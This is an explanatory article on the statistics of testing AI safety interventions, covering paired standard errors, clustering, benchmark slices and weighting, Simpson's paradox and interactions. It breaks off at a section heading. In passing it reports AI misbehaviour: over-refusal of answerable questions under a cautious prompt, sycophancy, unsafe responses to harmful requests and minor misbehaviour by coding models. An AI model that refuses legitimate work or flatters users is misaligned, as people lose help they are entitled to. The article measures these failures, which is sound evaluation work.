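# Choosing Subgroups and Benchmark Slices When Testing AI Safety Interventions

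## What is measured when a safety intervention is tested

A safety intervention is a change that developers make to an AI system to reduce unsafe behaviour, such as extra training, a filter on inputs or outputs, an instruction that the system receives before each request, or a second model that reviews answers. To test an intervention, researchers usually run the system with and without it on a collection of test requests and compare how often each version responds unsafely. A benchmark is such a collection together with a rule for scoring the responses. Most of the systems tested are language models, which take in and produce text.

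The measured effect of a safety intervention depends on the test requests as well as on the system. An instruction that stops a model from explaining burglary in English may do little in Swahili, and may also make the model refuse to help someone locked out of their own house. Researchers therefore divide benchmarks into slices, which are subsets of test items or runs that share a stated property, such as language or type of harm. Medicine has dealt with the same problem for much longer. A clinical trial may report its result separately for smokers and non-smokers. Statisticians call this subgroup analysis, and evaluators of AI systems have begun to borrow its methods.

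### One prompt and 1,000 requests

Suppose a developer writes a safety prompt, a short instruction to decline requests for help with serious harm, and places it before each of 1,000 harmful requests. The developer also sends the same 1,000 requests without it. Each request is an item. Each version of the system is an arm, and the version without the prompt is the baseline arm. A judge, either a person or another language model, labels every response safe or unsafe. The counts here are invented:

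| | Safe with the prompt | Unsafe with the prompt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe without the prompt | 860 | 20 | 880 |
| Unsafe without the prompt | 45 | 75 | 120 |
| Total | 905 | 95 | 1,000 |

The unsafe rate is 12.0% in the baseline arm and 9.5% with the prompt. The effect is the rate with the intervention minus the rate without it, so here it is −2.5 percentage points, and a negative effect is an improvement. (Many papers subtract the other way round and report improvements as positive numbers.)

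Now suppose 800 of the requests are in English and 200 are in Swahili. Unsafe responses fall from 96 to 72 in the English slice, an effect of −3.0 points, and from 24 to 23 in the Swahili slice, an effect of −0.5 points. The pooled effect is the weighted average of the two, 0.8 × (−3.0) + 0.2 × (−0.5) = −2.5 points. A different mix of languages would give a different pooled effect from the same model and the same prompt.

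The right number for the developer's question depends on the estimand, the exact quantity that a study sets out to estimate. *The estimands framework* (Kahan, Hindley and colleagues, 2024), a primer for medical researchers, distinguishes the estimand from the estimator, which is the method of calculation, and the estimate, which is the resulting number. In the example, the estimator subtracts one observed rate from another, and the estimate is −2.5. The estimand is still undecided because the developer has not yet said which requests matter.

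### Standard errors and paired differences

Another 1,000 requests of the same kind would give a somewhat different estimate. The standard error expresses the typical size of that variation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives it for language models by supposing that the items are a random draw from a very large, unseen "super-population" of questions. For a rate $p$ observed on $n$ independent items,

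$$SE(p) = \sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$$

This gives 1.03 points for the baseline arm and 0.93 for the arm with the prompt. If the two arms had answered different sets of requests, the standard error of the effect would be √(1.03² + 0.93²) = 1.38 points. The 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, would run from −5.2 to +0.2 points. This interval includes zero, so the developer could not rule out that the prompt does nothing.

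But the arms answered the same requests, and a request that draws an unsafe response from one version tends to draw one from the other. A paired analysis uses this. For each item it takes the difference between the arms: −1 if only the baseline response is unsafe, +1 if only the response with the prompt is unsafe, and 0 if the two agree. With $b = 45$ items of the former kind and $c = 20$ of the latter,

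$$SE_{paired} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{b+c}{n} - \left(\frac{c-b}{n}\right)^2\right]}$$

which comes to 0.80 points. The interval now runs from −4.1 to −0.9 and excludes zero, on exactly the same responses. As Miller shows, the variance of the effect shrinks by twice the covariance between the arms, divided by $n$. In the example the correlation between the arms is 0.67. Two versions of one model that differ only in a prompt will often agree this closely, so tests of interventions probably gain more from pairing than contests between unrelated models do.

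*Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) reports a real test of the same form. Four language models answered clinical questions, many of which lacked information a doctor would need. One arm used an ordinary prompt. The other used a prompt that told the model to list the evidence present and missing and to avoid a definitive answer when the evidence was insufficient. Overconfident answers, which the study counts as unsafe, fell from 592 to 296 out of 1,200 with the new prompt. In 348 pairs only the ordinary prompt led to an unsafe answer, and in 52 pairs only the new one did. The effect is −24.7 percentage points, with a published interval from −27.7 to −21.8. The formulas above give a standard error of about 1.5 points with pairing and 1.9 without.

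The standard error of 1.5 points is calculated as if the 1,200 pairs were independent, but they come from 300 items, each answered by four models. The four pairs from one item form a cluster, and extra pairs in a cluster add less information than pairs from new items would. In the extreme case, where all four models always changed together, the standard error would double to about 3 points. An effect of 24.7 points would still be far larger than that error, but an effect of 5 points could plausibly be due to chance.

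Clustering matters a lot for slices by language, since multilingual benchmarks often consist of one set of questions in translation. MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, has 2,500 items but only 250 distinct problems. Miller calculated its standard error as 0.86 points when ignoring clustering and 1.62 when allowing for it. On a reading test with many questions per passage, allowing for clustering about tripled the standard error. The usual remedy is to treat each cluster as one unit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions, never single paraphrases. It also cites a finding by Messing (2026) that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

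Noise is a bigger problem in slices because they contain fewer items. Suppose that the 65 disagreements in the invented example divide in proportion to the number of items, 52 in English and 13 in Swahili. The standard error is then 0.9 points in English and 1.8 in Swahili, and the Swahili interval runs from −4.0 to +3.0. That interval contains both zero and the English effect of −3.0, so the data do not show that the prompt works in Swahili or that it works less well there than in English.

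### Where slices come from

Many slices are by-products of how a benchmark was assembled. A study that merges several benchmarks can report each one separately, and the results can differ widely. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models for social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and over-refusal. The choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in outcomes, while the software wrapped around the model, which the study was designed to examine, explained 0.5%.

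Harm categories are another source of subgroups, but a coarse one. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) discusses work reporting that requests under a single label such as "violent wrongdoing" can split into quite different groups, such as operational planning and fictional role-play. The paper also points out that HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, gives one attack success rate across diverse categories.

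Gringras found that models scored 4.8 points safer on the bias test and 19.6 points safer on the sycophancy test when otherwise identical items were open-ended rather than multiple-choice. A program extracted the multiple-choice answers, while a language model judged the open-ended ones. The gap therefore reflects both the answer format and the scoring method, and is not evidence that the models themselves became safer.

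Slicing a benchmark by user group can mean grouping the people who send requests or the people who judge the responses. Yu and colleagues built a small benchmark of mental-health conversations for American teenagers, arguing that risks differ between populations. They also describe research in which men rated the same responses as less toxic than women did, so the label "unsafe" may depend on who rates the response.

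Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones need their own slice, because refusing them is a failure. Afrasyab tested for this kind of failure with diagnostic cases that contained enough information for a diagnosis. Correct diagnoses fell from 80.3% to 50.3% under the cautious prompt. The unsafe rate could not show this drop, because abstaining on an answerable question counts as safe.

An analyst can choose only slices that a benchmark contains. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only risks that their designers already knew and had specified, while 68% use isolated single-turn exchanges and so have no slice for manipulation that builds up over a conversation. Pass/fail proportions are the main or only measure in 79%. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, so in most of them a mildly rude reply and a usable weapon recipe can count the same.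 Only 34% state which risks they leave out. Most (89%) use fixed data, which has the advantage that every arm of a test can answer identical items.

The reviewers searched conference papers and preprints for keywords and filtered the results by hand. They coded benchmarks in batches until further batches showed no new patterns, which happened at about 160, then added 50 more as a check. This is a reasonable way to find common practices, but it doesn't give a random sample of benchmarks, and the reviewers call their counts "indicative trends".

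### Benchmark items and patients

Researchers use both clinical trials and safety evaluations to learn for whom, or for what, a treatment works. In both, the effect is a comparison between what happened and what would have happened to the same subjects under the alternative. In most trials, each patient receives only one of the treatments, so the other outcome remains unknown. Trialists assign treatments at random to make the groups comparable on average. In a safety evaluation, researchers can run the same benchmark item in every arm, using a fresh session each time so that the model has no memory of earlier runs.

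A tester can also run an item twice in the same arm, and the results may differ because language models usually choose their words partly at random. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing evaluation results, notes that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Suppose the baseline model in the invented example answers each of 130 requests unsafely half of the time. Two runs of the baseline arm would then disagree on about 65 items, as many as the two arms do. The disagreements between the arms are therefore evidence for the prompt only because they split unevenly, 45 to 20.

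Averaging over reruns reduces this part of the noise. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly, averaging two answers per question cuts the variance of a score by a third, and averaging four cuts it by half. No number of reruns in this example can cut it by more than two thirds, because the variation between questions remains. The reduction can be larger for paired comparisons. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, pairing and averaging together give a standard error a quarter to a half as large as pairing alone.

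Benchmarks compare less favourably with trials on sampling. Trial participants are volunteers and seldom a random sample, but a trial's eligibility criteria define a population, and the participants' characteristics show how well they represent it. Benchmark items are often whatever researchers wrote, collected or generated with another model. Miller's derivation only supposes that the items come from a super-population, and a standard error built on it covers the chance of drawing these items rather than others like them. It does not account for kinds of request that nobody included. One solution is to make the benchmark itself the target. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) distinguishes a finite target made up of stored model outputs from the wider quantity that they approximate. If the developer wants to know only what the prompt does on these 1,000 requests, the choice of items adds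 no uncertainty and reruns can make the answer as precise as desired, but few deployment decisions concern only 1,000 known requests.

### Writing down a precise claim

Drug regulators have a standard form for stating what a study measures, called an estimand. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which aligns drug regulation across countries, set it out in an addendum known as E9(R1), completed in 2019. In the American edition, the FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), an estimand has five parts. One of them covers "intercurrent events," which happen after treatment begins and change what the outcome means, such as a patient taking a rescue drug. Kahan and colleagues report that regulators in the United States and Europe require estimands in applications. However, according to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the experts behind the main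 checklist for publishing trials did not reach consensus on including them.

The five parts carry over to the safety prompt with little strain:

| Part of the estimand | In the example |
|---|---|
| Treatment conditions | One fixed version of the model at default settings, with and without the safety prompt |
| Population | Single-turn harmful requests, 80% in English and 20% in Swahili |
| Endpoint | Whether the named judge labels the response that reaches the user as unsafe |
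| Intercurrent events | If the provider's own filter blocks an answer, the judge labels the blocking message |
| Summary measure | Difference in unsafe rates, with every request counting equally |

The full claim is that adding the safety prompt to this model at default settings lowers the proportion of unsafe responses by 2.5 percentage points (95% interval 0.9 to 4.1). This applies to single-turn harmful requests, 80% in English and 20% in Swahili. The named judge labels which responses are unsafe, and all responses count whether or not the provider's filter intervenes.

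Each part rules out some other claim. A developer who wanted to know what the model would have written without the filter would need different data. The treatment conditions have to cover more than the prompt. *Using the ICH estimand framework to improve the interpretation of treatment effects* makes the same point about online therapy, where the programme is usually only the main part of what participants receive. When items come in clusters, the summary has to state whether it weights items equally or clusters equally. The *CRT-Estimands Framework* adds this requirement for trials that randomise whole groups, such as clinics.

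The choice of slices determines the population. The FDA text allows this to be everyone in the trial or a subgroup defined by a characteristic measured before treatment, such as language, source benchmark or harm category in a safety test. It also allows groups defined by how patients would respond to treatment, which are much harder to identify. In Afrasyab's study, with the models, prompts, judge and summary unchanged, the effect was −31.3 points on questions from practising physicians, −19.9 on general health conversations and −16.9 on diagnostic cases. On diagnostic cases with complete information it was −6.7, with an interval from −15.2 to +1.8. Each figure is correct for its own population, and the headline figure of −24.7 applies only to the particular mixture tested. The endpoint needs as much care as the population, because the effect on the same mixture was −13.1 when a second language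 model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged the same responses.

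## How the mix of slices sets the overall result

The pooled effect in the English and Swahili example gave each language a weight equal to its share of the requests. For any number of slices and any choice of weights, write $\Delta_k$ for the effect in slice $k$ and $w_k$ for the weight of that slice, with the weights adding up to 1. Then

$$\Delta_{pooled} = \sum_k w_k \Delta_k$$

Suppose a new filter lowers the unsafe rate by 12 points in slice A and raises it by 4 points in slice B. If slice A has weight $w$, the pooled effect is −12$w$ + 4(1 − $w$) = 4 − 16$w$. The filter looks helpful overall only if slice A has more than 25% of the weight. At 20%, the pooled unsafe rate rises by 0.8 points, and at 50% it falls by 4.0 points.

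A weighted average always lies between its smallest and largest components. If an intervention helps in every slice, the weights affect the size of the pooled effect but cannot make the intervention look harmful. If it helps in some slices and harms in others, an analyst can find weights that give either sign. *The Neighbour's Label* (2026), a paper from outside safety research, examines how including other lines from a dialogue in the training data affects programs that predict which kind of utterance comes next in it. Scores moved in opposite directions for utterances that continue the previous kind and utterances that switch to a new one. The pooled change was negative on two collections of dialogues and positive on a third.

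### Choosing the weights

Researchers can weight slices by number of items, frequency in use or severity of harm, or they can give each benchmark equal weight. To compare these, suppose slices A and B are separate benchmarks with 700 and 300 items. Of the harmful requests that real users send, 10% resemble slice A and 90% slice B. An unsafe response in slice A does ten times as much harm as one in slice B.

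| Weights | Weight of slice A | Pooled effect | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item count | 70% | −7.2 | How much did the unsafe rate change on this test set? |
| Equal by benchmark | 50% | −4.0 | How much did it change on the average benchmark? |
| Frequency in use | 10% | +2.4 | How much will it change for harmful requests from real users? |
| Frequency and severity | 53% | −4.4 | Will the total harm from those requests rise or fall? |

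In the last row, each slice's weight is its frequency times its severity (0.1 × 10 for slice A and 0.9 × 1 for slice B), divided by the sum of the two products. The result measures harm rather than a difference between two unsafe rates. In this example, the filter reduces total harm if an unsafe response in slice A is more than three times as harmful as one in slice B.

When someone merges several benchmark files and calculates one rate, each benchmark by default counts in proportion to how many prompts its creators happened to write. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) measured how evenly models performed across the subdomains of 19 language-model benchmarks. Removing items from overrepresented subdomains shifted the overall score substantially on benchmarks where performance was uneven, but comparatively little on the more even ones.

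The advantage of item counts is precision. If the slices are independent, the standard error of the pooled effect is

$$SE_{pooled} = \sqrt{\sum_k w_k^2 \, SE_k^2}$$

so a small slice with a large weight adds a lot of noise. If single items are equally noisy in both slices of the example, equal weights make the standard error 9% larger than item counts do, and frequency weights make it 65% larger.

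Weighting benchmarks equally keeps a large one from dominating the overall score. *RePolicy* (2026) evaluates a system that flags unsafe behaviour by AI agents, using six benchmarks with between 289 and 2,653 items. Each contributes one sixth of the overall score. If they were weighted by item count, the largest would have about nine times the weight of the smallest.

But the result under equal weights depends on how the test items were divided into benchmarks. If the creators of benchmark A had published it as two benchmarks, A's share would rise from 50% to 67% and the pooled effect would go from −4.0 to −6.7 with no change in any response. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a two-stage version, which averages evaluations within categories such as safety or instruction-following and then averages the categories. An evaluation alone in its category then counts five times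 as much as one that shares a category with four others.

Frequency weights are the natural choice for predicting what users will encounter. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the proportion of harmful prompts that a model fails to refuse by the proportion of real queries in the same category. Their example combines published refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, with category frequencies from WildChat, a collection of about a million real queries. The model failed to refuse 19.4% of the prompts about violence and extremism and 15.2% of the prompts for sexual content. Queries about sexual content were more than seven times as common, however. By the formula, the expected rates are about 1.5 per 1,000 queries for violence and 9.0 for sexual content. (The paper's own table gives the higher figure to violence, which appears to be a slip.)

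The example also covers hate speech and self-harm. Sexual content accounts for 36% of the failures across the four categories with equal weights and 85% with frequency weights. A filter that worked only on sexual content would therefore look more than twice as valuable with frequency weights.

This calculation assumes that the benchmark prompts in a category are about as difficult as the real ones, which they often aren't. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that 17.8% of responses were unsafe on difficult harassment prompts, which were built around cases that earlier models had handled badly. It also estimates that, in conversations typical of ordinary use, about 0.056% of turns would contain a potential violation of OpenAI's harassment policy. The two figures have different denominators, since the second includes turns on every subject. Still, multiplying the failure rate on the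 hardest prompts by the frequency of the topic would probably greatly overstate the risk.

Frequency of use can also affect the overall result more than differences in behaviour. In the benchmark of teenagers' mental-health conversations by Yu and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below the "good" standard in 12.5% of suicide-attempt scenarios. But the estimated burden of harm was about 14 times as large for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because the calculation assigned 59% of users to its platform and 3% to Claude's. A public health agency might want that estimate, but it wouldn't help a developer choose between the two models.

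Severity weights are the hardest to justify. Yu and colleagues report that only 14 of the 36 benchmarks that grade severity give a principled reason for their grades. Their own benchmark converts four clinical action levels into weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1 on the advice of experts. They also estimate that copyright failures might cost a medium-sized platform roughly $10,000 a year. The court awards they used are typically about $32,000, but the range within two standard deviations (on a logarithmic scale) runs from $345 to $2.9 million. A severity weight taken from such data could be wrong by a factor of nearly 100 in either direction.

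Analysts can avoid some of this difficulty by reporting each severity level separately. OpenAI did so when it compared GPT-5.5 with its predecessor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, on internal coding work. GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more often in several categories, but nearly all the misbehaviour was minor. At the second-highest severity level, the rate was 0.01% for both models, and neither reached the highest level. The older model would look better in a count of all misbehaviour but would tie with GPT-5.5 in a count of severe cases.

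Evaluators can also show the result under many weightings. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) uses a triangular plot for benchmarks with three categories. Each point in the triangle is one set of weights, and its colour shows which model wins under those weights. *HandWorldBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that generate video of hands, let the weight of each of its six categories vary between 1/12 and 1/4. In 47 of the 55 pairs of models, the same model ranked higher under every weighting in that range. The uncertain pairs were mostly in the middle of the ranking. Some evaluators let readers choose the weights. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) mentions a prototype leaderboard on which users reweight slices of prompts and recalculate the ranking. With only two slices, the analyst can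 state the weight at which the sign of the overall result changes, which was 25% for the filter above.

### When the mix changes between arms

So far both arms have had the same mix of slices. Before-and-after data from a deployed system often lack this property, because users change what they ask. Suppose that a developer adds a safety prompt and compares the month before with the month after:

| | Share of requests before | Unsafe rate before | Share of requests after | Unsafe rate after |
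|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy requests | 90% | 2% | 60% | 1% |
| Hard requests | 10% | 30% | 40% | 20% |
| All requests | 100% | 4.8% | 100% | 8.6% |

The unsafe rate fell in both slices, yet the total rose by 3.8 points. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951. *When Numbers Mislead Us* (2025) notes that Simpson did not consider it a paradox. The arithmetic involves no contradiction, because the total is an average that weights the slices 90% and 10% before the change, and 60% and 40% afterwards.

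The analyst can separate the two causes. With $w_k$ and $p_k$ for the share and unsafe rate of slice $k$ before the change, and $w'_k$ and $p'_k$ for the same quantities afterwards,

$$\sum_k w'_k p'_k - \sum_k w_k p_k = \sum_k w'_k (p'_k - p_k) + \sum_k (w'_k - w_k)\, p_k$$

The first term on the right is the effect of the intervention under the new mix, here 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × (−10) = −4.6 points. The second is the effect of the change in mix, 0.3 × (30 − 2) = +8.4 points. Under the old mix the effect of the intervention would be −1.9 points. Both −4.6 and −1.9 are valid pooled effects for different populations of requests, whereas +3.8 is not the effect of the safety prompt on any population. (Even the two valid figures assume that requests within each slice stayed equally difficult.)

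The total can mislead even without a reversal. *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (2025) lists several variants, including one in which an association appears in the total but in none of the slices. A safety prompt with no effect would produce this variant here. The slice rates would stay at 2% and 30%, but the total would rise from 4.8% to 13.2% because hard requests became more common. If they had become rarer instead, the total would have fallen and the same prompt would have appeared to work.

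Authors sometimes use the term "Simpson's paradox" more loosely. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) studied whether training a model to reduce one kind of bias makes other kinds worse. The pooled analysis found no such spillover, but a separate analysis of ambiguous questions found significantly more bias concerning physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability. The paper calls this Simpson's paradox. But the benchmark has the same mix of questions before and after training, so results on other questions more likely offset or diluted the harm. Reporting the slices separately would reveal either problem, but only a difference in mix can push the pooled effect outside the range of the slice effects.

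Running identical items in both arms rules out that difference. Every $w'_k$ then equals $w_k$, the second term of the formula is zero, and the pooled effect is a weighted average of the slice effects. This fails if items go missing from one arm. If a safety filter returns an error message for some hard requests and the analyst discards those errors, the arm with the filter is left with an easier mix. Scoring the error messages or removing the same items from both arms keeps the mixes equal.

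Developers can apply the same principle to deployment data by replaying old conversations through the new system. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI took anonymised conversations with GPT-5.4 Thinking and had the new model write a new final response. To compare coding agents, it ran both models from the same starting points and used a simulator for the responses of outside tools. Another model, asked to tell the original record from the simulated one, picked the original 52.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

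Replay has its own biases. When OpenAI reran GPT-5.4 Thinking on its own past conversations, the estimated rates of unsafe responses differed from those in the original data. A replayed conversation also includes the old model's earlier turns, and a new model might have responded differently and changed the course of the conversation. Success against a fixed set of attacks does not show that an intervention will work against attackers who adapt.

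### One fine-tuned model on four benchmarks

Two benchmarks can support opposite conclusions about the same change to a model, even when each benchmark uses identical items in both arms. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) studied fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts a finished model to a task. Earlier work had found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. The researchers fine-tuned two Llama and two Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on five datasets: general instructions (Alpaca), school mathematics (GSM8k), school science (ARC), harder science (Science10k) and yes/no reading questions (BoolQ). For each combination of model and dataset, they tried four training configurations and saved the model after each of five passes through the data.

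The safety test used 1,840 harmful prompts from four benchmark subsets, and another model, Llama Guard 3, judged the responses. BeaverTails-Eval supplied 700 prompts, BeaverTails-Intent 500, SORRY-Bench 440 and XSTest 200, so a single rate over all prompts gives them weights of 38%, 27%, 24% and 11%. Other defensible rules give very different weights. For example, SORRY-Bench has 44 risk categories and BeaverTails-Eval has 14. In a test of only these two, SORRY-Bench would have 39% of the weight if every prompt counted equally, 50% if each benchmark did, and 76% if each risk category did.

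The benchmark results differed most clearly for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model after training on GSM8k. Its rate of harmful responses ended well below the starting model's on SORRY-Bench but above it on BeaverTails-Intent. Someone who used only one of these benchmarks would therefore conclude that mathematics training had made the model safer or less safe, depending on which one they chose. Sampling noise could explain part of the difference, since a rate near 5% on 440 prompts has a standard error of about 1 percentage point, but determining how much would require a formal test for differing effects. In any case, whether a pooled result for this model shows a rise or a fall in harmful responses depends on how much weight each benchmark has.

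The study also tested SafeLoRA, a safety intervention applied after fine-tuning with LoRA. LoRA is a low-compute method that trains small additional matrices and leaves the original model unchanged. SafeLoRA takes the difference between a model's weights before and after safety training as the "safe" direction of change. If the LoRA update is too dissimilar from that direction, SafeLoRA projects the update onto it. The following table shows how the percentage of harmful responses changes when SafeLoRA replaces ordinary LoRA, calculated from the published rates. For both methods, it uses the version of each model that was most accurate on its task.

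| Fine-tuning task | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Qwen 4B | Qwen 8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k | −4.0 | −3.8 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −2.6 |
| Science10k | −2.5 | +3.1 | −5.8 | +4.0 | −0.3 |
| ARC | −5.9 | −1.3 | −43.0 | −17.1 | −16.8 |
| BoolQ | 0.0 | +2.2 | 0.0 | +1.1 | +0.8 |
| Average | −3.1 | +0.1 | −12.6 | −3.3 | −4.7 |

SafeLoRA reduces harmful responses by an average of 4.7 points when all 16 combinations are weighted equally, but by only 0.7 points when ARC is excluded. The two largest improvements are for Qwen models on ARC, where ordinary LoRA often led to incoherent answers that the judge labelled unsafe. The overall figure therefore depends mostly on one task whose scores are doubtful.

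Harmful responses increased in five of the 16 combinations, one of them by only 0.03 points. The increases of 3.1 and 4.0 points on Science10k are more than four times their standard errors, even without pairing, so the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain them. They could still partly reflect chance variation in training, which a standard error over prompts does not measure.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also report the safest of up to 20 SafeLoRA versions of each model. It was safer than ordinary LoRA in 15 of the 16 combinations. The exception was Qwen 8B on Science10k, where the harmful rate rose by 0.9 points. However, the comparison favours SafeLoRA because the SafeLoRA version was chosen for safety and the LoRA version for accuracy. The effect on accuracy also varied. On Science10k, the most accurate SafeLoRA version of Llama 1B answered 47.4% of questions correctly, against 55.4%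 with LoRA, whereas on GSM8k both Qwen models became safer and more accurate. For a developer working with one model and one task, the matching cell of the table is more useful than the overall average.

### SafeRI and the weight of over-refusal

Besides the 200 harmful prompts that Vishnubhotla and colleagues used, XSTest contains 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, which measure over-refusal. In *SafeRI*, Ma, Gu and colleagues (2026) used both parts to test an intervention on models that accept images as well as text. The intervention monitors a response as the model generates it. When a detector predicts that the next piece of text is likely to be unsafe, the intervention switches on a LoRA module trained to redirect the response. The researchers compared this with the unmodified model and with an "always-on" version that applied the module throughout.

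The safety score is the plain average of five benchmarks, and higher scores are safer, so a positive change is an improvement here. SafeRI raised the average on all four models tested, by 2.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B, 0.7 for Qwen3.5-4B, 1.2 for Qwen3.5-2B and 0.8 for Llama3.2-Vision-11B. The separate benchmarks are less uniform:

| Change from the unmodified model | SPA-VL | AdvBench | HADES | XSTest | MSSBench | Average |
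|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeRI, Llama 11B | +3.0 | +2.8 | −0.2 | −4.1 | +2.4 | +0.8 |
| Always-on, Qwen 2B | +3.0 | +1.2 | +3.6 | −18.5 | +1.4 | −1.9 |

For the Llama model, the gain becomes a loss if XSTest has more than about 33% of the weight and the other four share the rest equally. XSTest has 20% of the weight in the published average. On the small Qwen model, leaving out XSTest would turn the always-on version's loss of 1.9 points into a gain of 2.3. A paper that tested only harmful prompts could have reported this version as a clear success.

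The weights also determine which intervention scores higher overall. On Qwen3.5-9B, the always-on version has a slightly higher average than SafeRI, 89.4 against 88.9, but SafeRI leads once XSTest has more than 24% of the weight. Ma and colleagues prefer SafeRI largely because it lowered general ability on that model by only 0.2 points, while the always-on version lowered it by 7.4. That argument is reasonable, but it rests on a separate set of benchmarks, not the safety average.

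The smaller gains may not be reliable. Over three training runs, the standard deviation of SafeRI's safety average was 0.12 points for the 9B model and 0.35 for the 2B model. The gains of 2.3 and 1.2 points on those models are well above that variation. If the other two models vary as much as the 2B model does, their gains of 0.7 and 0.8 points are only about two standard deviations.

### Items in the wrong slice

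All of these calculations assume that each item is in the right slice. The earlier filter had effects of −12 points in slice A and +4 in slice B. If the slices are equal in size and a labelling error swaps 20% of the items in each, the measured effect becomes 0.8 × (−12) + 0.2 × 4 = −8.8 points in A and 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × (−12) = +0.8 points in B. The error shrinks the measured gap between the effects from 16 points to 9.6.

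In general, if a fraction $a$ of the items labelled A belong in B and a fraction $b$ of those labelled B belong in A,

$$\text{measured gap} = (1 - a - b) \times \text{true gap}$$

provided that the errors are unrelated to how the intervention performs on an item. Rare slices suffer most. Suppose that 10% of items belong in slice A and that the labeller classifies 90% of the items in each slice correctly. Of every 1,000 items, 90 from slice A and 90 from slice B then receive the label A, so half of the labelled slice is wrong. The measured gap falls to 7.8 points.

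When slices are weighted by item count, swapping labels leaves the pooled effect unchanged because the same items are still in the average. Swapping can change the conclusion when the weights come from another source, such as how often each slice occurs in use. In the example with equal slices and 20% swapped, suppose the analyst weights the slices by frequency in use, 10% for A and 90% for B. The true pooled effect is +2.4 points, but the measured effect is 0.1 × (−8.8) + 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ −0.2, so a filter that is harmful overall would appear slightly beneficial.

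Errors of this size are plausible when a language model assigns the labels. To build the BeaverTails-Intent subset, Vishnubhotla and colleagues had GPT-4o sort prompts into innocuous, dual-use and harmful groups, then drew 500 from the harmful group. They checked 100 classifications by hand and agreed with 78. The check covered all three groups, so the error rate among the 500 harmful prompts could be higher or lower than 22%.

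An unclear boundary between permitted and disallowed requests can also create an apparent effect. In OpenAI's tests on hateful content, the proportion of acceptable responses fell from 94.3% with GPT-5.4 Thinking to 86.8% with GPT-5.5. OpenAI investigated and attributed the lower score to requests to translate text containing disallowed content. Its policies allow such translations, so those requests belonged in a slice of permitted requests.

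## When an intervention helps in one slice and harms in another

A pooled effect near zero can mean that an intervention does nothing in any slice, or that it helps in some slices and harms in others. Statisticians call it an interaction when an intervention's effect differs between slices. In the invented examples, the safety prompt's effects differed in size, at −3.0 points in English and −0.5 in Swahili. The filter's effects differed in sign, at −12 points in slice A and +4 in slice B.

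A difference in sign usually matters more for decisions than a difference in size. If the two slices are equally common, using the filter everywhere lowers the unsafe rate by 4 points. Using it only on slice A lowers the rate by 6 points, provided that the developer can recognise slice A requests as they arrive. A difference in size matters mainly when the intervention has drawbacks. A prompt with no drawbacks is worth adding in both languages, but an improvement of 0.5 points in Swahili may not justify many extra refusals.

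Showing that an intervention helps in one slice and harms in another also takes more evidence than showing that its effects differ. Suppose the effects in two slices are −6 and +1, where positive values mean harm, and each has a standard error of 2. The 7-point gap is statistically significant, but the 95% interval for the second slice runs from −2.9 to +4.9, so the data don't show that the intervention does harm there.

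### Testing the difference itself

Suppose instead that the effects are −6 points in slice A and −2 in slice B, again with standard errors of 2. The 95% interval is −9.9 to −2.1 in A and −5.9 to +1.9 in B. Only the interval for A excludes zero, so an analyst might report that the intervention works in A but not in B. That conclusion compares two verdicts and never tests whether the effects differ. For independent slices, the test uses

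$$D = \Delta_A - \Delta_B, \qquad SE_D = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2}$$

Here $D$ is −4 and its standard error is √(4 + 4) = 2.8. Their ratio, $z$, is about −1.4, and the interval runs from −9.5 to +1.5. If the true effects were equal, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 16% of the time.

Checking whether two intervals overlap can cause the opposite mistake. With effects of −8 and −2 and the same standard errors, the intervals overlap between −5.9 and −4.1. But the difference of 6 points has a $z$ of about 2.1, which is significant at the usual 5% level.

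Slices that contain the same questions in different languages aren't independent. The analyst can subtract each question's effect in Swahili from its effect in English, then average these differences and calculate their standard error. If a prompt tends to help with the same questions in both languages, this gives a smaller standard error than the formula above.

For more than two independent slices, a single test can cover all of them:

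$$Q = \sum_k \frac{(\Delta_k - \bar{\Delta})^2}{SE_k^2}$$

where $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average effect with each slice weighted by $1/SE_k^2$. If all the true effects are equal, $Q$ will be close to the number of slices minus one on average. With five slices, it exceeds 9.5 only 5% of the time. A large $Q$ is evidence that some effects differ, but further comparisons are necessary to find out which.

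### Why interactions need more data

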